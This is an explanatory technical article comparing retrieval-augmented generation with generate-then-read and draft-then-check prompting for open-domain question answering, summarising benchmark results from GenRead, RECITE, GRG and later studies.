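# Generate-then-read versus retrieve-then-read prompting for question answering

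## What changes when a model drafts before it retrieves

A language model can answer a question from facts it learned in training or from documents retrieved after the question arrives. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) calls a task knowledge-intensive if a person could not reasonably do it without consulting an outside source. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) ties eleven datasets of such tasks to one snapshot of Wikipedia, covering fact checking and dialogue as well as question answering. In open-domain question answering, the system is not told which document holds the answer.

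Parametric knowledge is what a model can reproduce from its weights, the numbers set during training. A closed-book answer relies on this knowledge alone. Lewis and colleagues combined it with a searchable index of Wikipedia and called the result retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches with the question, and the model then answers from the passages found. Five years later, *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) still used that design as the baseline for describing 128 heavily cited studies.

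In draft-first methods, the model writes an answer or a background passage before any retrieval. The system can then read the draft, search with it, or check it against documents. The order of these steps determines when the model's parametric knowledge enters the process and whether a document can still correct it. The draft may contain a fact that the search would have missed, but its errors can misdirect the search or go uncaught when the draft is checked.

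### The parts of standard RAG

Retrieval works on a collection cut into short pieces. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) split the articles in the December 2018 English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title. A retriever selects some of these passages, perhaps five or a hundred, and a reader produces the answer from them.

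The older retrievers match words. TF-IDF scores a passage higher the more often it contains the question's words, and rare words count for more than common ones. BM25 extends TF-IDF with a setting for how much repeated words add to the score and a correction for passage length. BM25 needs no training, but its weakness is that it depends on near-exact matches, as Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, when the useful passage has the word "villain".

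Dense retrieval replaces word counts with vectors. The Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) of Karpukhin and colleagues uses one neural network to turn the question q into 768 numbers and another to do the same for each passage p. The score is their dot product:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

DPR computes the passage vectors once and stores them, so a new question needs only one new vector and a fast lookup. Training teaches it to score a passage known to answer the question above wrong passages, including one that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2% for DPR. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is partly because the SQuAD question writers were looking at the passage and reused its words.

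DPR needs labelled pairs of questions and passages. Izacard and colleagues' Contriever does not, because it treats two random spans of the same document as a matching pair and spans of other documents as mismatches. It beat BM25 on 11 of the 15 datasets in the BEIR benchmark when judged on the top 100 results.

Both dense retrievers encode question and passage separately, so neither compares the two texts word by word, as a reranker does. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019) feeds the question and one candidate passage together into a single network, which outputs the probability that the passage is relevant. Running that over 21 million passages for every question would take far too much computation, so a faster retriever first draws up a shortlist. For example, *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) uses BM25 to fetch 100 candidates and keeps the five that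 the reranker MonoT5 ranks highest.

Earlier reader models copied a span of text from a passage, whereas the reader in Lewis and colleagues' system writes its answer freely. On Natural Questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, and a copying reader would score zero on those. So standard RAG also uses parametric knowledge, but it does so after retrieval and without producing any text that a later step could inspect.

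### Six orders

Here, q is the question, search(x) is the set of passages the retriever returns for the text x, write(q) is a background passage the model writes from memory, and answer(…) is a short answer given the inputs in brackets. In check(…), a model call known as the refiner takes a draft answer and evidence, then keeps or replaces the draft.

| Order | Steps |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | a = answer(q) |
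| Retrieve-then-read (standard RAG) | P = search(q); a = answer(q, P) |
| Generate-then-read | g = write(q); a = answer(q, g) |
| Draft as search query | g = write(q); P = search(g); a = answer(q, P) |
| Draft and retrieved text together | g = write(q); P = search(q); a = answer(q, g, P) |
| Draft-then-check | a₀ = answer(q); P = search(q); a₁ = check(q, a₀, P) |

The name "generate-then-read" causes confusion. It comes from *Generate Rather Than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022), whose method, GenRead, retrieves nothing. *FlexiQA* (Chen, Li and Yan, 2024) uses the term in the same sense and contrasts it with retrieve-then-read. Draft-then-check also starts with writing, but it consults a collection before the final answer, so a result for one method is weak evidence about the other.

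The mathematics of GenRead and RAG looks almost identical. Both give the probability of an answer as a sum over documents d:

p(a | q) = Σ p(d | q) · p(a | d, q)

In RAG, the retriever supplies p(d | q), the probability of passage d given question q, and d must be a passage in the index. In GenRead, the language model supplies this probability, and d can be any passage the model might write. Neither system can sum over all possible passages, so RAG keeps the top few and the basic form of GenRead keeps one.

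Draft-then-check variants differ in what they use as the search query. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues study the variant shown in the table, which searches with the question alone. CounterRefine, a 2026 system by Huang and Deng, also searches with the draft answer.

### One invented question through each order

Everything in this example is invented. The question is "Who designed the Kestrel Street Library?" and the collection holds two relevant passages:

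- Kestrel Street Library: "The library opened in 1931 to a design by Ada Thornbury. Edwin Pell added the reading room in 1958."
- Edwin Pell: "Pell was the architect of the harbour office and several other public buildings on the Marlowe Bay waterfront."

The right answer is Ada Thornbury. Suppose that one model drafts "Ada Thornbury" from memory and another drafts "Edwin Pell".

A closed-book prompt modeled on the one Kashani Motlagh and colleagues use tells the model to give a short answer based only on the question and its existing knowledge. The only input is the question. One model outputs Thornbury and the other outputs Pell, with no later step.

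Under retrieve-then-read, the question itself goes to the retriever. The library's name is enough for BM25 to find the library passage. The prompt contains the question, both passages and an instruction to treat the evidence as authoritative where it clearly answers the question. Neither model has written a draft, so both should output Thornbury, though a careless reading of the first passage could still produce Pell.

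Generate-then-read takes two calls. Yu and colleagues' first prompt is "Generate a background document to answer the given question", followed by the question. Asked who designed the Kestrel Street Library, a model that remembers correctly might write, "The Kestrel Street Library, designed by Ada Thornbury, opened in the early 1930s." A model that misremembers might write, "Edwin Pell designed the Kestrel Street Library as part of his work on the Marlowe Bay waterfront." A second prompt presents that text as a passage and asks the question again, and the models answer Thornbury and Pell respectively. The second model reads its passage correctly, but the passage is wrong and neither call consults the library's real entry.

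When the drafted passage serves as the search query, it goes only to the retriever, and the final prompt contains the question and retrieved passages, as in standard RAG. A draft naming Thornbury closely matches the library entry. The Pell draft shares "Pell", "Marlowe Bay" and "waterfront" with the entry on Pell, so that entry may rank first. If it does, the reader model can still answer Thornbury when the system passes on two passages, since the library entry is one of them, but with only one passage it receives just the entry on Pell, who is the wrong man.

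Putting the draft and the retrieved text side by side gives the second model a contradictory prompt, because the draft credits Pell and the library entry credits Thornbury. The order alone does not determine which one the model should follow.

In draft-then-check, the final prompt contains the question, the candidate answer, the passages and a rule. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tell the refiner to replace the candidate "only when the evidence clearly supports a different answer". If the candidate is Pell, the library entry is counter-evidence, meaning a document that supports the right answer against a wrong draft, and the refiner should switch to Thornbury. If the search had returned only the entry on Pell, the rule would have left the wrong answer in place. If the candidate is Thornbury, the refiner should change nothing, but the same passage also mentions Pell, and a refiner that switches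 to that name will replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Test sets and measures

Six sets of questions recur in the experiments:

- Natural Questions: real queries to Google, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles; 3,610 test questions.
- TriviaQA: trivia questions and answers from the Web; 11,313 test questions in the split Karpukhin and colleagues use.
- WebQuestions, or WebQ: questions from Google's suggestion service whose answers are entries in the Freebase database; 2,032 test questions.
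- PopQA: 14,267 questions, with no training portion.
- SimpleQA: short factual questions with one accepted answer each, which OpenAI published in 2024.
- HotpotQA: multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one Wikipedia page and come with the supporting sentences labelled.

Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to an accepted answer, ignoring case and punctuation. It is stricter when fewer answers are accepted. Yu and colleagues count an average of 14.02 accepted answers per question in TriviaQA, including aliases, but only 1.79 in Natural Questions. One of their generated answers, "Geoffrey Palmer", was marked wrong because the label was "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer". They also cite an estimate that about 16.5% of the questions in Natural Questions have answers that change over time, so a model can be marked wrong for giving a current answer. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues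 instead have a second language model judge whether an answer means the same as an accepted one, so their percentages are not directly comparable with exact-match scores from other studies.

Recall@K scores the documents rather than the final answer. It is the share of questions for which the top K documents contain an accepted answer or, in datasets like HotpotQA, the labelled evidence. It works for generated documents as well as retrieved ones. However, a document can contain the answer without supporting it. For the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god, DPR returned a passage about the Olympic Games at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, which counts as a hit although a reader could hardly infer the answer from it.

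### Repairs and harms

Checking a draft against retrieved passages can repair a wrong answer or harm a right one, and Kashani Motlagh and colleagues give an example of each. When asked who wrote the song "Going to Kansas City", the model wrongly drafted Charlie Christian. The top passage credited Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller, and the refiner changed the answer to match. When asked for the second wife of Henry VIII, the model correctly drafted Anne Boleyn. The top passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the refiner changed the answer to Anne of Cleves.

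The remaining questions are right both before and after the check (preserved) or wrong both times (unrecovered). Draft accuracy is the preserved share plus the harmed share, and accuracy after checking is the preserved share plus the repaired share. Subtracting one from the other gives

accuracy after checking = draft accuracy + repair rate − harm rate

with every term a percentage of all questions. In Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' run with DPR, that is 47.38 + 9.32 − 3.05 = 53.65. Because the base is all questions, a harm rate of 3.05 means that about 6.4% of the correct drafts were lost.

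An average gain doesn't show how many drafts the check repairs and how many it harms. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues imagine two systems that each add three points. One repairs 3% of drafts and harms none, while the other repairs 13% but turns another 10% from correct to wrong. Checking every draft makes sense for the first system, but for the second it would help to know which drafts to leave alone.

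### The reasons for each order

Searching first lets engineers replace the index when facts change, without retraining the model, and lets anyone who doubts an answer look up the passages behind it. Chen and colleagues contrast asking where the next Olympic Games will be held with asking who wrote *The Razor's Edge*. The answer to the first question changes over time, so their system always sends such questions to retrieval.

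Yu and colleagues see three problems with retrieved passages. Fixed 100-word blocks include irrelevant text. Encoding the question and passage separately allows only a shallow comparison between them. And because the encoder has to process the whole collection, engineers keep it small, so it lacks the knowledge held in a very large model. A model that generates its own passage attends to every word of the question as it writes. This would explain why a generated passage might beat a retrieved one, but not why it should beat a closed-book answer from the same model, as it did in their tests. They argue separately that writing a document is closer to what the model did in pre-training than giving a bare answer is, so it draws out more of the model's knowledge. They concede that the generated passage can be out of date or false.

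Searching with a draft is meant to close the gap in wording between a question and the passage that answers it. The draft reads like an encyclopaedia entry, so it may share vocabulary with the real entry even when it gets the key name wrong. Whether that helps depends on how heavily the retriever weights the wrong name relative to the correct words around it.

Giving the model both its draft and the retrieved text makes sense if memory and search fail on different questions. But the two can contradict each other, as they do in the Kestrel Street prompt, and Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of simple merging in their own tests partly to such conflicts.

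Draft-then-check keeps the closed-book answer by default and changes it only if the retrieved documents justify a change. This protects a correct answer when retrieval returns nothing useful, whereas a standard RAG prompt still requires the model to answer from poor passages. However, including a wrong candidate in the prompt alongside the evidence may bias the refiner towards that answer. A simpler alternative is to produce the closed-book and standard RAG answers independently, then train a model to choose between them.

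## GenRead: answering from documents the model writes itself

Yu and colleagues built GenRead on InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI offered in 2022. In the basic version, the same model writes a background document and then answers the question from it. GenRead uses no document collection, so any gain over asking the question directly comes from drafting with information already in the model's weights.

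### One document per question

GenRead replaces the sum over documents in the formula given earlier with a single term. It takes the most probable document, d̂, and outputs the answer that maximises p(a | d̂, q). In the zero-shot experiments, which use no training examples, d̂ is approximate because greedy decoding picks the most likely next token at each step without revisiting earlier choices.

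This shortcut can change the answer. In the invented Kestrel Street Library example, suppose the model would write one of three documents. One credits Edwin Pell and has probability 0.40, and two credit Ada Thornbury, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. If the reader always copies the name it finds, the full sum gives Thornbury 0.60 and Pell 0.40. Keeping only the most likely document gives the wrong answer, Pell.

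Yu and colleagues compared GenRead with the closed-book model and with the same model reading a retrieved document. These are the exact-match percentages:

| Document given to InstructGPT | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| Its own (GenRead) | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |
| From Google search | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| From DPR | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
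| From BM25 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| From Contriever | 18.0 | 51.3 | 16.6 |

GenRead beat the closed-book answer on all three sets, by 4.9 points on average. The paper's text reports an average of 6.9, which doesn't match its table. Some of the gain depends on how the reading prompt is worded. The GenRead and retrieval scores are averages over three wordings, and on WebQ GenRead scored 22.7, 26.4 and 24.8 with the different wordings.

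GenRead roughly tied with Google retrieval on two datasets and beat it on WebQ. It also came within about a point of DPR on Natural Questions, even though DPR had been trained on these datasets. On TriviaQA, InstructGPT did worse with a passage from BM25, Contriever or DPR than with no document at all. A likely reason is that the prompt told the model to rely on the passage, which often lacked the answer. The top passage contained an accepted answer for only 46.2% of questions with BM25, 34.0% with Contriever and 53.2% with DPR, while InstructGPT answered 57.5% from memory. Part of GenRead's strong performance therefore comes from the weakness of a single retrieved passage, and a system that reads ten or a hundred passages is harder to beat.

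### Ten documents that differ

To compete with such systems, GenRead needs several documents per question, and they have to differ. Running the same prompt ten times produces near-copies. Nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the likeliest candidates, varies the wording but still tends to repeat the same facts. Yu and colleagues therefore vary the examples in the prompt:

1. InstructGPT writes one document for each question in the training set. BM25 can supply these documents instead.
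2. GPT-3 turns each question-document pair into a vector of 12,288 numbers. K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, sorts the vectors into K clusters, where K is the number of documents wanted.
3. For each cluster, GenRead draws five pairs at random, puts them in the prompt as worked examples, and asks for a document on the new question.

With K = 10, each question gets ten prompts and ten documents. The clusters have no labels. Varying the examples is meant to make the model draw on different parts of its stored knowledge. Clustering itself adds only about one point of exact match on each dataset, compared with drawing the five examples from the whole training set. That is roughly half of the method's 2.2-point average lead over nucleus sampling, and the rest seems to come from having examples in the prompt at all.

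The effect shows up in Recall@K:

| Documents from | Natural Questions, K = 1 / 10 / 20 | TriviaQA, K = 1 / 10 / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 44.6 / 74.5 / 79.5 | 53.2 / 75.3 / 79.0 |
| GenRead, nucleus sampling | 40.1 / 66.2 / 70.6 | 65.1 / 81.6 / 83.8 |
| GenRead, clustering | 48.0 / 70.9 / 74.5 | 69.6 / 82.9 / 85.1 |

GenRead's first document is better than DPR's on both datasets. But DPR improves faster as the number of documents, K, grows, since each new passage comes from a different place in Wikipedia, and it is ahead on Natural Questions by the tenth document.

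Recall@K gives full credit for a single accepted answer, while answer coverage measures the share of all accepted answers that appear in ten documents. DPR had higher coverage than clustered GenRead on Natural Questions (67.9% to 61.7%), but GenRead was higher on WebQ (62.1% to 58.8%) and on TriviaQA (76.5% to 67.3%) when aliases did not count as separate answers. One WebQ question, which asks what type of music Mozart composed, has five accepted answers. Ten sampled documents were credited with only one of them, "chamber music", which appeared nine times. Ten clustered documents added "opera" and "classical music". The matching is crude, since the sampled documents mention "operas" but got no credit for "opera".

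Yu and colleagues trained a reader called Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) to write the final answer. It encodes each document separately with the question and combines them as it writes. With three billion parameters and ten clustered documents per question, FiD scored 71.6 on TriviaQA and 54.4 on WebQ. The same reader scored 66.3 and 50.8 with ten DPR passages, and 70.1 and 53.6 with ten Google results. On Natural Questions, DPR scored higher than GenRead, 50.1 to 45.6. Mixing generated and retrieved documents beat both, as the next section describes. Of four InstructGPT models from 150 million to 175 billion parameters, only the largest wrote documents good enough to beat DPR.

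Writing ten documents also takes about 3,000 times as much computation as one DPR lookup, according to an estimate in the paper's appendix. DPR must first encode all 21 million passages, but after about 2,500 questions it has used less computation in total than GenRead.

### Are generated documents easier to read?

A reader may do better on generated documents simply because more of them contain the answer. To separate this effect from how clearly the documents state the answer, Yu and colleagues kept only the questions for which both the retrieved and the generated documents included a correct answer. On these questions, the FiD reader was more accurate with clustered documents than with DPR passages, scoring 86.8% versus 80.2% on TriviaQA, 66.7% versus 63.3% on WebQ, and 64.0% versus 63.1% on Natural Questions. With plain sampled documents, it scored 58.7% on Natural Questions, lower than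 with DPR passages.

For the question about Zeus's patron city, DPR's passage only hinted at the answer, while InstructGPT's document begins "Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia". The model generates the document from the question, so this sentence restates the question with an answer filled in.

However, the test does not separate clarity from repetition. "Olympia" appeared in one of DPR's ten passages and in nine of the ten clustered documents. That repetition could lead the reader model to choose the name, however well each sentence is written. Repetition helps when the name is right, but it would make a wrong name just as persuasive.

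### Why writing first can beat asking directly

The first call may produce "Olympia" when a direct question does not because a passage is closer to pre-training text than a bare answer is. Yu and colleagues make this point, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* with a student in a closed-book exam who is asked for the tenth decimal of π. The student has probably never read the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but has read 3.1415926535 many times, and can recite it and count.

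RECITE was developed at about the same time as GenRead. Its prompt contains a few questions paired with real passages, and the model recites a passage for the new question and answers from it. RECITE does this 20 times and takes the most common answer, which roughly restores the sum over possible documents that GenRead cuts to one term. On Natural Questions, recitation raised exact match from 25.8 to 28.7 for Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters, and from 31.5 to 35.8 for OpenAI's Codex. The baseline was a direct answer without voting, so some of the gain may come from voting. On HotpotQA, where the comparison method also voted over 20 attempts, PaLM still scored higher with recitation (26.5) than with step-by-step reasoning (23.7).

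Sun and colleagues also gave two of the models the labelled passage and BM25's top passage for the same Natural Questions items:

| Context | UL2 (20 billion parameters) | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 31.5 |
| Recited from memory | 14.2 | 35.8 |
| BM25 top passage | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Labelled correct passage | 41.0 | 49.3 |

The weaker model did better with BM25, and the stronger one did better with its own recitation. Both did much worse than when they were given the right passage, so most of the room for improvement was in finding the fact. The errors on TriviaQA are consistent with this, since none of UL2's 20 recitations contained the answer for about 21% of the questions, while for only about 6% a recitation contained the answer but none of the final answers gave it.

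In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning, a built-in form of drafting, can be switched on or off. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 20.6% of SimpleQA Verified (a cleaned 1,000-question subset of SimpleQA) with reasoning off and 27.9% with it on. The benefit was no larger on multi-step questions than on simple ones.

The researchers then replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose to 26.2%, so much of the single-answer gain came from the extra computation that extra tokens allow, whatever their content. The content matters too, as results show when the model gets many attempts per question. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, deleted any statement that gave the answer away, and supplied the list to the model with reasoning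 off. This worked better than filler of the same length. For example, the model at first got the tenth king of Nepal wrong, but named him correctly when given its own list of the first nine.

That second experiment is close to GenRead with the answer removed from the document. It suggests that a generated document helps both by giving the model more steps of computation and by adding related facts to its context. Yu and colleagues could not separate these effects with their two prompts.

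### Out-of-date facts

Some of GenRead's deficit on Natural Questions comes from answers that depend on the date. Yu and colleagues checked 100 of its predictions there by hand. Exact match accepted 49. Another 29 were rejected because of problems with the dataset, 13 because the answer depends on the date and 16 because the labels left out acceptable answers. The remaining 22 were real errors. Accepting all 29 would raise the score from 49% to 78%, but DPR's predictions did not get the same review, and its score would presumably have risen too.

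DPR's advantage on questions whose answers change over time has little to do with retrieval quality. The labels and DPR's index both follow Wikipedia as of December 2018. Asked for the top-ranked tennis player, DPR returned Rafael Nadal, which matches the label. GenRead and Google both returned Novak Djokovic, which was right by 2022 but was marked wrong. The appendix cites another group's finding that replacing the 2018 Wikipedia with the December 2021 version lowered a retrieval system's score on this set by 4.4 points. GenRead trails DPR by a similar margin, 4.5 points, with the trained reader, though this doesn't prove that dates caused the gap.

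When InstructGPT was tested in 2022, its training data was more recent than the questions. A deployed system, however, may be asked about events that happened after its training ended. Yu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both concede that a model answering from memory would need more training to learn about those events.

### Invented facts

Some of the 22 real errors involve generated documents that are false. Asked who died in the first episode of *Stranger Things*, InstructGPT wrote that the monster kills Will Byers, who survives, and the reader answered "Will". DPR's passage mentioned Barb, one of the accepted answers, and its reader got the question right. Asked who played the judge in *Good Will Hunting*, InstructGPT named Robert Sean Leonard instead of James P. Flynn. It also credited the first declaration of human rights to George Mason, author of the Virginia Declaration of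 Rights. The labeled answer was "Cyrus Cylinder", which is contested, and DPR's answer was also wrong.

These cases show that a false document can carry its error into the answer, but not how often. Gekhman and colleagues measured something similar for the facts a model states while reasoning. They ran 100 reasoning attempts per question and checked every stated fact using a model with web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the attempts with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question and found a smaller gap. Keeping only the attempts with correct facts throughout would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but identifying them required web search.

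### Little-known facts

InstructGPT could only write down what it had learned in training, and the standard test sets ask mostly about well-known things. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA to cover less well-known subjects. Its questions come from entries in the Wikidata database, such as a film and its director, and a subject's popularity is measured by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Larger models did better on popular subjects but hardly any better on obscure ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with six billion parameters scored 15% and GPT-3 scored 19%.

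The same study ran GenRead on ten models. Smaller models gained little or nothing from writing a document first. GPT-3 gained a good deal overall, but its scores on little-known subjects stayed low, as one would expect if drafting mainly recovers facts the model has seen often. GenRead was also slow, taking 70 seconds per question with a 20-billion-parameter model.

Adding a passage retrieved by Contriever corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and harmed 10%. The top passage contained the answer in 88% of the corrected cases but only 14% of the harmed ones. Most of the harm was on questions about popular subjects, which GPT-3 could already answer. The researchers therefore set a popularity threshold for each type of question, using retrieval for subjects below it and the model's own knowledge for those above it. With Contriever below the threshold and GenRead above it, GPT-3 reached 46.5% accuracy,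 5.3 points more than the best single method.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail on obscure facts because they never stored them, which was the natural conclusion in 2022. They gave models the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where a fact appears and asked them to supply the fact. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but they failed on a quarter to a third of them when asked directly without reasoning first. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from pages in the least-viewed fifth and could directly recall 63.3% of those. For the most-viewed fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

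This changes how much drafting can be expected to help with rare facts. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that such models had stored but could not state directly, and at most a fifth of those they had not stored. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, the reverse of GPT-3's pattern with GenRead. However, every fact in this test comes from Wikipedia, which covers fairly prominent things and which model developers are likely to include in training. A model may have nothing to recall about an internal company document or a local news item.

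### What the 2022 results are worth now

GenRead's 2022 results compare an old model with old retrievers, so they don't carry over directly to current systems. The extra prompt is also less useful now, because current models write reasoning before they answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested whether such models benefit from being told to think step by step about factual questions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The test did not include a separately written document, but these small gains suggest that current models already get much of the benefit GenRead gave InstructGPT without the extra prompt.

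Training can take the idea further. *SSRL* (2025) trains a model to search its own memory, and this model beat baselines that called a real search engine. *ZeroSearch* (2025) uses one model to write documents in place of a search engine, so that another model can practise searching cheaply. This is weaker evidence for drafting because the writing model's prompt includes the correct answer, so its documents can contain facts it could never have produced from memory.

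Search has improved more than document generation. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) sorted multiple-choice questions by whether they fall inside or outside what the models know. Without search, five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered 98.5% to 99.5% of the inside questions correctly, so a document could add almost nothing. On the outside questions, they scored 19% to 39% without search. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast reached 83% and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 59%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small gained little or nothing. The scores without search were low partly because the models often declined to answer. When they did answer, they were right 69% to 79% of the time.

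The gap is clearest on questions about changing facts. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised accuracy on claims about such facts by 27.0 points for the small model Qwen3-8B and by 42.1 points for GPT-OSS-120B. On BrowseComp, a set of deliberately hard-to-find facts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without tools and 49.4 points higher with search, according to *LiveBrowseComp* (2026). The same study found smaller gains on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, where tools added only 5.8 to 9.0 points for three other models. Closed-book scores on well-known benchmarks can also be inflated, since some of the answers may already be in the training data.

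Models don't always use search when it is available. *BlindToChange* (2026) gave agents tasks that depend on whether a particular person has since died. GPT-5.4 skipped search on 58.5% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 56.5%, relying instead on memory that could be out of date. When Gemini did search, it was right 80.5% of the time. At high effort, GPT-5.4 searched on 97.5% of the tasks and was the most accurate model tested.

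## Giving the model its own text and retrieved text together

With GenRead's trained reader, DPR passages gave better results on Natural Questions and generated documents gave better results on TriviaQA and WebQ, so combining them might work better than using either alone. When Yu and colleagues gave both to the three-billion-parameter FiD reader, it averaged about 61.5% exact match over the three datasets, 5.7 points higher than with DPR passages alone and 4.4 points higher than with generated documents alone.

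Part of this gain could come from reading more text. In a separate test with a smaller FiD reader, Yu and colleagues replaced ten of DPR's passages with ten generated documents, keeping the total the same, and the mixture still beat DPR alone. Mixing also helped on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, where the reader was right 91.8% of the time with both kinds of text, 90.2% with retrieved passages alone and 89.6% with generated documents alone.

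*Generator-Retriever-Generator Approach for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdallah and Jatowt, 2024) applies the same idea in a system called GRG. InstructGPT writes 10 to 50 documents for a question, and an embedding model picks the two or five closest to the question. In parallel, a dense retriever called EMDR fetches passages using only the question, not the generated documents. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned on the training questions, then reads both sets of documents and writes the answer.

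These are exact-match scores, with five documents for the LLaMA rows:

| Documents | Reader | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved (EMDR) | EMDR's own, 0.44 billion | 71.4 | 52.5 | 48.7 |
| Retrieved (DPR) | LLaMA, 7 billion | 69.3 | 42.6 | not tested |
| Generated (GenRead) | FiD, 3 billion | 71.6 | 45.6 | 54.4 |
| Generated | LLaMA, 7 billion | 71.8 | 44.5 | not tested |
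| Both (COMBO, an earlier hybrid) | 3 billion | 74.6 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Both (GRG) | LLaMA, 7 billion | 76.8 | 58.5 | 56.0 |

GRG beat the retrieval-only and generation-only systems on all three datasets. Its reader is larger than most of the others, but with the same LLaMA reader, GRG still scored 5.0 points more on TriviaQA than generated documents alone. Its 14-point gain over retrieval alone on Natural Questions is harder to interpret because the retrieval-only LLaMA run used DPR while GRG used EMDR. EMDR with its own small reader scored ten points more than LLaMA with DPR, so much of the gain probably comes from the better retriever. On WebQ, GRG scored 1.6 points more than GenRead, which was slightly ahead of COMBO.

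### Questions where only one text is right

The FiD and LLaMA readers had practised on thousands of training questions, which may have taught them how far to trust each kind of document. Many systems skip that step and put both texts into the prompt of a general-purpose model. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, noticed that such a model sometimes answers correctly from retrieved text alone and then fails once generated text joins the prompt. To study this, they collected questions on which the two texts disagree:

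1. Contriever retrieves its top passage for each of 12,367 questions from Natural Questions and 20,150 from TriviaQA. A language model writes a document for the same question with GenRead's prompt.
2. The prompt also asks for a set number of words, because GenRead documents often exceed 250 words while a passage has about 100, and length alone might sway the reader. The average lengths ended up within 3% of each other.
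3. The reader model answers the question from each text separately. The question stays in the set only if each answer appears word for word in its text, which lets the researchers trace a later answer to its source.
4. The question stays only if exactly one of the two answers is correct.

The model then sees both texts, in random order, and answers again. Since it has already answered each question correctly from the right text alone, a model that could tell which text to trust would score 100%. These are the exact-match scores when each model reads its own documents:

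| Model | Natural Questions, generated text right | Natural Questions, retrieved text right | TriviaQA, generated text right | TriviaQA, retrieved text right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 | 94.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 | 94.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 18.6 | 92.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 21.5 | 81.2 | 22.2 |

To measure the preference itself, Tan and colleagues define

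DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret)

where ρ_gen is the share of final answers that match the answer from the generated text, and ρ_ret is the share that match the answer from the retrieved text. The value runs from −1, when the model always follows the retrieved text, to 1, when it always follows the generated text. On questions where the retrieved text is right, the ideal value is −1. GPT-3.5, on 457 such questions, matched the generated text 67.83% of the time and the retrieved text 12.91% of the time, so its DiffGR was 54.92 / 80.74 = 0.68. The other 19% of its answers matched neither text, and the measure leaves them out.

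### What the preference costs

For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the generated text was right on 1,120 questions and the retrieved text on 763. The two sets add up to 1,883 questions, a total that Tan and colleagues do not calculate.

- GPT-4 with both texts: 0.9134 × 1,120 + 0.1769 × 763 ≈ 1,023 + 135 = 1,158 correct, or 61.5%.
- Following the generated text every time: 1,120 correct, or 59.5%.
- Following the retrieved text every time: 763 correct, or 40.5%.
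- Choosing perfectly: 1,883 correct, or 100%.

GPT-4 tends to favor the source that is right more often, but it gets only 38 more questions right than a rule that doesn't use the retrieved passage. Llama 2 7B does worse than that rule, scoring 46.5% against the rule's 50.7%.

GPT-4 also prefers generated text when it is the less reliable source, so the preference helps only when the model that wrote the text is accurate. When GPT-4 read documents written by Llama 2 7B, the generated text was right on 600 of the disputed questions and the retrieved text on 1,627, so always following the retrieved text would have been right 73% of the time. Yet on a subset of 545 questions where the retrieved text was right, GPT-4's answer matched the wrong generated text 62.2% of the time and the retrieved text 26.4%.

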